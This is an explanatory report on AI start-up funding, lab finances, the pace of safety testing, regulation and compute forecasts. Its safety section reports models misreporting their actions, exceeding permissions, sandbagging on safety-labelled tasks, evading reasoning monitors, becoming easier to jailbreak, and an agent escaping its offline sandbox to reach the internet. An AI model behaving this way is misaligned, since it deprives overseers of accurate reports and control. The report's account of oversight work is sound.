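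First funding rounds used to be small, but they can now exceed $1 billion. Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), a Paris company, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeCun was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Investors valued AMI at $3.5 billion before the investment, so they got a little under a quarter of the company. Jeff Dean, who left as Google's chief scientist in August, has since raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, a company of 43 people, according to UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*. That is about $28 million per employee. Radical Ventures was one of the two lead investors.

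In the first weeks of 2026, more than 40% of the money in seed and Series A rounds (a start-up's first two main rounds) went into rounds of $100 million or more, according to figures from the data company Crunchbase cited in *$100 million-plus funding rounds used to be incredibly rare* (Garfinkle, 2026). The article's headline misstates this as 40% of all rounds. A few huge deals can dominate one month's total, and January's included $480 million for the lab Humans& and $300 million for Ricursive Intelligence.

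These sums are small beside a leading lab's budget. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan. At that rate, all the money neolabs have raised would last Anthropic about seven months, and AMI's first round would last five and a half days. Research and development spending is a fairer comparison, because most neolabs don't have the cost of serving customers. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of the year, and AMI's money would have covered 19 days of it.

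Computing takes well over half of a typical neolab's spending, according to Radical Ventures. If a lab spends $600 million of a $1 billion round on computing at $5 per chip-hour, it gets 120 million chip-hours. A training run the size of Grok 4's, the largest known, would take roughly 88 million on the same chips. The lab could therefore afford one such run, with about a quarter of its computing left for all its experiments.

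That helps explain why Nvidia invests in more of these companies than any venture capital firm does. As with its stake in Anthropic, Nvidia gets some of the money back through chip sales, and the lab gets a place in the queue for chips. Radical Ventures thinks guaranteed access to computing for several years is now harder to get than money.

### Why some could last

A new lab doesn't need to match Anthropic's budget if it is trying a different approach. AMI wants to build "world models", which learn from video and other data about the physical world to predict what will happen next. Other labs work on models that keep learning after their initial training, or that write a whole block of text at once and then refine it. Flapping Airplanes is looking for ways to train models with much less data and computing power. Every company that trains large models would want such a method if it worked.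 Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January and another $1 billion later in the year without a product on sale, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*.

No neolab has yet shown that its approach beats the standard one, and a large lab could adopt a good idea soon after it became known. The argument for pursuing different aims is therefore strongest for labs that can keep their methods secret or are very hard to catch up with.

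New labs can risk less money by building smaller, specialised models. Noeri, founded by two Stanford professors and launched with $110 million, builds AI that improves at one company's own tasks. It says customers must now choose between paying more for the best model and accepting worse results from a cheap one. Noeri's system can use other firms' models, closed or open, so a better release from OpenAI could improve its product instead of making it obsolete. These claims come from Noeri's press release, which includes no customer results.

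Investors can come out ahead even if most of the labs fail. Suppose their $40 billion buys about a quarter of each of 40 labs, and later funding rounds shrink those stakes to a tenth. If one lab became as valuable as Anthropic was on its first day of trading, about $1.75 trillion, their stake in it would be worth $175 billion. With about a 23% chance of one such success, they would break even on average, even if the other labs were worth nothing. An investor who backs only one lab has a much smaller chance of owning part of such a success.

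Neolab founders are valuable even apart from their research. More than 40 of them came from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three leading labs on Radical Ventures' list combined. If the research fails, a larger company may still pay for the people, which Radical Ventures treats as the middle outcome for a neolab, between reaching the frontier and running out of money.

### What works against them

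A lab pays for computing every time a customer uses its model, and competition limits what it can charge. According to two studies cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), open-weight models cost 70% to 90% less to use than closed models of equal ability. A new lab with a merely good model has to compete with those prices, and leaders such as Anthropic have been cutting theirs too.

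New labs also face competition that changes while they are building. Radical Ventures gives the example of Magic and Poolside, which set out to build models for programming and then had to compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

A neolab may lose its staff before it runs out of money. It can have billions of dollars but only a few dozen people, and Radical Ventures says the big labs offer some of them ten times their current pay. The founders' skills reassure investors, but they also give rivals a reason to hire the founders away, which could easily break up the company.

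### Deals for staff

In 2024, three large companies hired the leaders of well-funded AI start-ups and paid to license their technology without buying the start-ups. The payment figures below are press estimates.

| Start-up | Hired by | Raised before the deal | Reported payment | Payment compared with money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Microsoft, March 2024 | About $1.5 billion | $650 million | 43% |
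| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | About $415 million | $330 million | 80% |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | About $190 million | $2.7 billion | 14 times |

Inflection's investors did worst by this measure, although the company had raised $1.3 billion nine months earlier. The comparison is rough, because the start-ups also had unspent cash and their investors kept shares in what was left of the companies.

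All three companies survived in some form, though not always as AI labs. Inflection turned to software for businesses, and Character.AI kept its chatbots but stopped training large models from scratch.

The people buyers pay for don't always stay. Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of Character.AI and the main reason Google wanted a deal with the company, left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the deal. Buyers may pay less for the next founders as a result. There are also fewer buyers now, since most of the big cloud companies already have their own lab or a partner. Regulators have looked at these deals, but Britain's competition authority cleared Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff in September 2024, after deciding that it counted as a merger.

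### Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence

Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had any products. It then launched Tinker, a service for customising models, and in July 2026 released its first model, Inkling. Inkling is an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, designed for companies to train further on their own data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Thinking Machines Inkling* that the lab admitted Inkling wasn't the best model available.

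Inkling 2 Small, which followed in November, scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 that month and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Thinking Machines is therefore far from the frontier. It has also lost about a third of its team, some of them to Meta, according to Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

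The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports that the lab is discussing a valuation of $40 billion or more, over three times its 2025 valuation. Investors may be interested in its business of helping companies make their own models, which doesn't require the top score. But Thinking Machines hasn't published its revenue, so outsiders can't judge how well that business is doing.

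Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Ilya Sutskever's lab, is worth $32 billion, has a little over 50 employees and sells nothing. It raised its first $1 billion within four months of starting in June 2024. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia invested in July 2026 and that SSI said the investment would let it increase its computing tenfold within a year. Neither company disclosed the amount. Press reports put it at $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $7 billion to $8 billion.

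SSI has no customers to serve and few people to pay, so it can decide how fast to spend its money. But some of its investors are pressing for a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. One of them, Gavin Baker of the fund Atreides, said a first model was days away. By early December, no public launch had been reported.

### The Chinese labs on the stock market

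Two Chinese labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they have to publish their accounts. Zhipu raised about HK$4.3 billion and MiniMax HK$4.82 billion. MiniMax raised another HK$16.04 billion, about $2 billion, from shares and bonds in July, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*.

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
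|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan (about $140 million) | $117 million |
| Growth in a year | 400% | 283% |
| Net loss | 2.0 billion yuan, down from 2.4 billion | $358 million, down from $402 million |
| Adjusted net loss | 1.96 billion yuan, up 12% | $293 million, up 111% |

Both companies' net losses shrank, but those figures include accounting charges that have little to do with running the business. Without the charges, both companies' losses grew from a year earlier, according to Caijing's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026). Their combined revenue for the six months was about $260 million, roughly what Anthropic took in every day and a half in the third quarter.

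Zhipu spent 2.1 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue. Its market value briefly passed HK$1 trillion in June, then fell by nearly half, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). Analysts expected an adjusted profit by 2028 and revenue of 5 billion yuan for all of 2026. To reach that revenue, Zhipu would have to sell more than four times as much in the second half as in the first, when its revenue was about 30% below forecasts, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting their prices.

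MiniMax is growing quickly, and Caijing reports that its revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $800 million by August. But its gross margin was only 17.9% in the first half, according to MiniMax (2026). Its other costs were about $630 million a year on the adjusted figures. At that margin, MiniMax would need about $3.5 billion in annual revenue to cover those costs. With Anthropic's 85% margin, its August revenue would already have covered them.

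MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash at the end of June. Together with the July money, that would cover almost six years of losses at the first-half rate, or about two if losses keep doubling every year. These estimates assume the whole adjusted loss is paid in cash, which is only roughly right. Even so, neither lab is close to shutting down, and both can sell more shares if their prices hold up.

### What happened to America's carmakers

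Many young industries attract a rush of companies and then lose most of them. The American economist Steven Klepper explained this pattern in *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (1996). The main idea is that research is worth more to a bigger company. If a company spends r on making its product more cheaply and saves s(r) on each of the Q units it sells, it gains

s(r) × Q − r

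When research lowers the cost of making each unit, a company that sells ten times as many units saves ten times as much, so it does more research and lowers its costs further. Early companies tend to benefit most because they have had the longest to grow. As they expand, prices fall. Eventually a newcomer that starts small can't cover its costs however good its ideas are, so companies stop entering the industry. The smallest and least inventive existing companies then begin to drop out.

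The American car industry is Klepper's best-known case. Companies began selling cars in the 1890s, and 82 new producers entered in 1907 alone. The number of producers peaked at more than 270 in 1909 and fell to nine by 1941. Over the same period, output rose from about 124,000 cars a year to 3.8 million, and the average producer's output rose from fewer than 500 cars a year to more than 400,000. Ford cut the price of its Model T from $850 in 1908 to under $300 by the mid-1920s, and by the 1930s General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made more than 80% of the cars.

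The decline was slow, however. From 1909 to 1941 the industry lost about a tenth of its producers each year on average. At that rate, about 24 of 40 neolabs would remain after five years and 14 after ten.

### Do AI labs fit the pattern?

The cost advantage exists in AI. Suppose a new method costs $100 million to develop and cuts the cost of serving customers by 10%. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, so it would recover the money in about two and a half months. MiniMax, whose direct costs were about $96 million over the same period, would need more than five years, and its current models would have been replaced long before then. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) also argues that economies of scale could concentrate the market, even though the leading labs were competing fiercely at the time.

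Klepper also found that new carmakers tended to last longer if their founders had worked for leading producers. This is good news for neolabs, because many of their founders have worked at leading AI labs. Being early also matters less than it may seem. Ford started in 1903, when dozens of rivals were already selling cars, and Anthropic now earns more than OpenAI, which is six years older.

Companies are still entering, though, so the shakeout hasn't properly begun. The number of first-time model producers seems to have peaked in 2023, but most of those producers were small. Funding for neolabs was doubling every two quarters when Radical Ventures made its count. In Klepper's theory, falling prices discourage newcomers, but neolabs' investors mostly ignore today's prices because they are betting on a product that doesn't exist yet.

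Open-weight models weaken the theory further. A small AI company can download a trained model and improve it for a few hundred thousand dollars, whereas a small carmaker had no similar way to get a factory like Ford's. Björkegren cites a 2025 study by Demirer and colleagues, which found that the number of open-weight developers had grown faster than the number of closed-model developers since 2023. In the marketplace they studied, the two kinds of model gained and lost share as their prices and abilities changed, so customers treat them as substitutes.

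That helps companies that build on other people's models and hurts those that pay for pre-training. When a lab publishes its weights, other firms can also sell access to the model, which keeps prices near the cost of running it. This may partly explain MiniMax's thin margin. The other part is that each use of a model costs money to serve. In a Beijing Business Today article republished by Caijing, Li Di, founder of the Chinese start-up Nextie, said that selling access to models is more like renting out cloud computers than selling software, where one more user costs almost nothing.

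Some labs also don't need to make a profit from their models. Aramco and China Telecom have state backing, and governments may keep paying for a national model that loses money. Alibaba, Tencent, Google and Meta can fund their labs from other businesses. The labs most at risk are independent ones that train large general-purpose models from scratch and have neither a rich owner nor high margins. Zhipu and MiniMax fit that description, and so will many neolabs once they start selling.

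When such a lab fails, it will probably stop training frontier models before it shuts down. It can switch to another developer's open-weight model, as Character.AI did after Google hired its founders, and keep releasing products under its own name. The number of companies that announce new models could then hold steady while the number that pre-train them falls.

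## Can safety testing and regulation keep up?

Post-training can change how a model behaves, so each release needs checking even when it reuses an existing pre-trained network. Labs do most of this checking themselves, and outsiders can't examine every release thoroughly at the current pace. OpenAI released a model about every 23 days in 2026, but one of the outside assessments it agreed to in November will take six weeks and another will take four months.

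### What labs test, and who helps

Before a release, testers check whether a model has dangerous abilities, whether it behaves as its users intend, and whether its safeguards hold up against misuse.

The abilities that worry labs most are cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI's policy for these risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds named High and Critical. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6.2 Astra was later the first model OpenAI released that reached High for AI self-improvement, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

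The self-improvement tests resemble a researcher's job. In one, the model gets the code and logs from a failed OpenAI experiment and has to find the cause. In another, it has to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy.

Behavioural tests check whether models lie about their work, exceed their permissions or hide their aims. Safeguard tests check whether jailbreaks work and whether OpenAI's monitoring software detects when a model misbehaves.

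Outside groups repeat some of this work, and OpenAI has given them early versions of its models since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the testers of its o3 model as the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research (which studies deception by AI models) and the security company Pattern Labs. They received both early checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and the final candidates for launch. Testing the final version matters because training continues after the early checkpoints, so earlier results may not hold for the model that customers get.

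Outside testers sometimes reach different conclusions from the lab that built a model. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings can be true, since one kind of violation can become more common while the total falls.

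Outside testers also disagree with each other. In biology, OpenAI's own tests showed little change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. A single short round of testing would have given only one of these results.

### How long testing takes

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week for safety checks, compared with months for earlier models. METR said it had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It thought the models could probably do better on its benchmarks than they had in its tests, and noted that o3 tended to cheat on tests. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. METR also said that testing a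 model's abilities before launch is not enough to manage the risks, however well it is done.

Labs still seldom publish how many days testers had with a particular model. The lengths of some longer projects are known. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system for three weeks in the summer of 2026, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the lengths of the assessments by Apollo Research and Transluce, a research group that examines how labs test their models. The UK institute spent five months building a single hacking test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

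The table compares these lengths with OpenAI's average pace in 2026, counting small models as well as flagships.

| Work | Length | OpenAI releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's review | 3 weeks | about 1 |
| Transluce's first assessment | 6 weeks | about 2 |
| Apollo Research's assessment | 4 months | about 5 |
| Building the UK hacking test | 5 months | about 7 |

Running a test can be much quicker than building one. The UK test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with no planted way in. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. The median run took about 15 hours, and testers can run several at once. It cost $168, so all 12 runs cost roughly $2,000.

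The Zero Energy test went out of date within one model generation. GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, solved every run it finished. The institute now needs a harder test, because one that every new model passes can't show which model is more dangerous.

### How quickly tests wear out

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how often eight labs beat their own records on 20 benchmarks from Epoch AI's archive. For each lab and benchmark, they averaged the time between the lab's successive personal bests.

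When the benchmarks were grouped by subject, the median lab's gap was typically between 2.5 and 3.3 months, with reasoning at the short end and overall indexes at the long end. OpenAI's median was 2.6 months, Anthropic's 2.9 and Google's 3.6. The figure for safety, 2.5 months, is weak because it comes from three labs and one cybersecurity benchmark.

A test maker who publishes results every three months would therefore usually have something new to report, while one who publishes yearly would miss several steps. Dave and colleagues used the three-month figure in a simulation of six labs competing for customers, to test whether keeping test questions secret makes scores better predict customer satisfaction. In the runs where language models made the labs' decisions, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three.

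One of the three tested clinical reasoning. It mainly measured medical knowledge, but the secret version gave more credit for general reasoning, which the simulated labs had worked on because other benchmarks rewarded it. Scores went up, but the models were no more useful to people who needed medical knowledge. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it doesn't show that real secret tests have this flaw, but it gives test makers a reason to check that the secret questions measure the same skills as the public ones.

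A benchmark can also remain useful after its stated difficulty becomes outdated. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) uses questions on which the models available in August scored between 47% and 75%. Seven weeks later, 22 of the 108 models on the leaderboard scored above that range, and the best had reached 92%. The test still separated strong models from weak ones, but its stated score range had held for only about six weeks. The benchmark tests knowledge about Taiwan, not safety, but a safety rule that depends on a fixed score could become outdated in the same way, because the score becomes a weaker indicator of relative risk as models improve.

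More time wouldn't solve every problem, because some models recognise tests. Xia reports that Apollo Research found signs of this in 41% of its samples of GPT-6.2 Astra at high reasoning effort. In a double-blind experiment, METR gave the model research tasks labelled either "safety research" or "capabilities research". The model completed nearly 40% fewer of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks were labelled "safety research". thezvi suspects that the model also underperformed on biology tests, whether or not it did so on purpose. Testers who can't tell a weak model from one that is underperforming may conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

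### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI slowed its own releases several times in 2026. On 10 August it paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra over the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the pause as possibly the first public case of its kind. After more testing, OpenAI released the model on 3 September in stages, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

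On 28 September OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting what it had done. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported its actions. Mint adds that the model continued tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe.

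Part of the cause was GPT-6.1 Astra's greater persistence, an improvement over earlier models, which tended to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and caution, because a model that keeps looking for a way to finish a job is also more likely to find one that its user wouldn't have allowed.

OpenAI stopped the launch but continued the research, planning to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and use it for other GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the day after the announcement and a week after GPT-6 Sol. According to *OpenAI lancia GPT-6.1 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said the new model came close to GPT-6 Astra's performance at a fifth of the price per token, and was better than GPT-6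 Sol at obeying explicit restrictions and reporting when its search tools had failed.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. That was between two and a half and seven weeks later than an October launch would have been. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

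The rework didn't fix everything that had worried Jain, since GPT-6.2 Astra hid known obstacles from users even more often than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become easier to jailbreak. It changed what the models refuse, which partly solved the problem. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading software that monitors its reasoning. Its overall alignment scores were about the same as GPT-6 Astra's. thezvi argues that similar scores amount to losing ground, because more capable models are harder to test and their scores are less trustworthy.

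Testing delayed one flagship model by several weeks, even though OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to launch it. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests, and decided when the model was good enough. No law required it to hold the model back, and nothing prevented a rival from releasing one with similar faults.

The delay also didn't protect against models that misbehave before release. On 20 September an OpenAI research agent, which was supposed to work offline, used a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach a public chatbot. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use by its most powerful models until it had added precautions. This pause in research did more to limit risks inside the company than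 any launch delay could.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators work inside a lab and can examine its internal models, records and safeguards without waiting for a launch. In an early trial, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public summary was broad and did not indicate what OpenAI had removed.

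In September, Anthropic promised evaluators access like an employee's after agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise on 12 September. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had received this access. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions, but it can't veto their reports.

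On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to examine whether models could work against their developers without anyone noticing. They will check whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tough tests bring it out, whether models have tried it in internal use, and whether monitoring would catch it.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.
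- **Transluce** will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It plans a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which will include how test results affect release decisions.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). thezvi adds that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge.

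OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so, which is a real protection, but readers won't learn what the statement was.

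METR has also tried assessing companies on a regular schedule. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored them. This approach is better suited to frequent releases because the workload depends on the number of labs rather than the number of releases. Assessing each of the seven labs that Segreto tracks twice a year would take 14 assessments, compared with about 46 flagship releases a year at the pace of early 2026. But a lab could train and release several models between assessments.

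### Rules that apply to models and rules that apply to companies

Laws on frontier AI differ in what triggers them. The EU's AI Act applies to individual models, requiring developers to evaluate each one that poses systemic risk, while the American state laws mostly set duties for companies.

| Law | Who or what it covers | Main duties | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | August 2025 |
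| California SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

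The New York and California details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit rule from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Epoch AI's list of 33 models above the EU threshold ends in mid-2025, and the number has grown since. Regulators' workload depends on how they treat updates. The EU counts a developer's later versions as the same model, so GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't count separately if OpenAI built it on the same base as GPT-6 Astra, even though the two behave differently. The developer's duties continue through such updates, but regulators have no new model to prompt a review.

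Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires a lab to get a regulator's permission before launch, so faster releases mean more paperwork but don't create a backlog of models awaiting approval.

Rules based on companies avoid arguments about what counts as a new model, but the revenue threshold in New York's law excludes Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing, whatever it trains. The fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which OpenAI earned about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

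Unlike the other state laws, the Illinois audits could provide an outside check on whether a company follows its published framework. But the auditors will need enough skilled people, and the most experienced evaluators are already busy inside the labs.

Prosecutors can also act after something has gone wrong. Alabama opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and a culture that puts fast model development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

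### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and other industry leaders called for a slower pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that labs must be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" when they aren't confident enough about safety.

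In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs, and government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The waiting period would slow research, and customers could still get new models during it. The size of the delay depends on how much AI speeds up the work. Suppose researchers could work s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, but must wait w days to use it. The work they do during the wait would have taken only w/s days with the new model, so they lose w − w/s days.

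| If the new model makes research | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times as fast | 30 days | 45 days |

The rule would therefore slow labs only a little if AI is a modest help to researchers, and most if AI has started to improve itself quickly, which makes it a sensible brake. The delay would also give evaluators a fixed period, which they don't have now, to examine a model before anyone relies on it.

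The phrase "much stronger" is the rule's weak point. Labs already split their progress into many small releases, and a lab could do the same with its internal models so that no single step triggers the wait. A workable rule would have to measure total improvement since the last model that evaluators cleared.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford large compliance teams and already have evaluators in their offices, so mandatory testing would cost them relatively less than it would cost a neolab. Government power to block training could also stop a challenger from catching up. But the waiting period would apply first to the company with the strongest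 model, so it would be an odd thing to propose to protect a lead.

Foreign competition is a separate difficulty. Estimates in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the American ones. A single 45-day delay would leave most of that lead intact. But if American labs accepted three such delays a year and Chinese labs accepted none, the American labs would lose 135 days a year, more than four months. This is why the July letter asked for an international effort and Pachocki wants international coordination.

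Delaying public releases instead would widen the gap between what labs have and what everyone else can use. If a lab's models improve by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, holding each one back for another 60 days leaves the public version about 2.3 points further behind. METR measured a rate of 29 points a year at Anthropic, on the company's own version of the index, and at that rate the public version would fall 4.8 points further behind. The lab's staff would keep using the new model, while outside researchers would have less chance to find its faults and companies would wait longer to use it to defend their computers. Staged releases reduce these drawbacks, as when OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to cybersecurity organisations before its other customers.

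Delaying public launches would not have prevented the most serious incidents either. OpenAI had not released the models that broke into Hugging Face or the agent that got online in September.

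## How far can chips, power and training time carry the pace?

Chips, electricity and time limit new base models much more tightly than the updates that labs build on them. Labs already have enough chips to release a small post-trained update every day. Releasing a new base model every day, each as big as the largest known one, would take a large share of the world's AI chips.

### How Epoch AI forecasts the number of large models

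In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many notable models would pass various levels of training compute by 2030. It first estimated the size of each year's largest training run by multiplying the cost of the computing cluster by the computing speed a dollar buys and by the length of the run.

For early 2025, it puts the largest cluster at about $3 billion. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, cost $24,000 to $48,000 with its share of servers and networking, so at the middle price the money buys about 83,000 chips. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run comes to

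83,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP

By Epoch AI's estimate, xAI's Grok-3 used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, on a cluster that cost around $4 billion.

Three more inputs describe the rest of the field: the number of notable models published each year, the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the distribution of compute across models since 2010, with a few very large models and many much smaller ones. The program draws each year's models at random from that distribution, counts those above the threshold and adds them to the total from earlier years.

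The number of models above a fixed compute threshold rises faster over time because the largest training run grows about 4.6-fold a year in the median scenario. A training run of 10^26 operations was close to the frontier at the start of 2025. Two years later it would be less than 2% of the size of the largest run, and fairly ordinary models would exceed it.

Epoch AI varied three of the inputs to make its scenarios.

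| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above a tenth of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

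The median scenario extends past trends. In the conservative one, companies finish the clusters they were already building and then stop spending more. In the aggressive one, investors pay in advance for AI that they expect to automate much of the economy.

To test the method, Epoch AI applied it to data up to 2022 and predicted the number of new models in 2024 at four high compute levels. The predictions were off by five models on average, and by 8.5 when the forecast started from 2019. That is decent for a rough method, but training compute had followed a steady trend throughout, and a forecast to 2030 depends on that trend continuing.

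*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) instead divided the world's total stock of AI computing among models of different sizes, and forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's median count rises from 80 at the start of 2028 to 235 at the start of 2030, so it would be near the top of that range at the end of 2028. The two forecasts aren't fully independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's list of notable models and so leave out any models missing from it.

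### Three known models against a forecast of thirty

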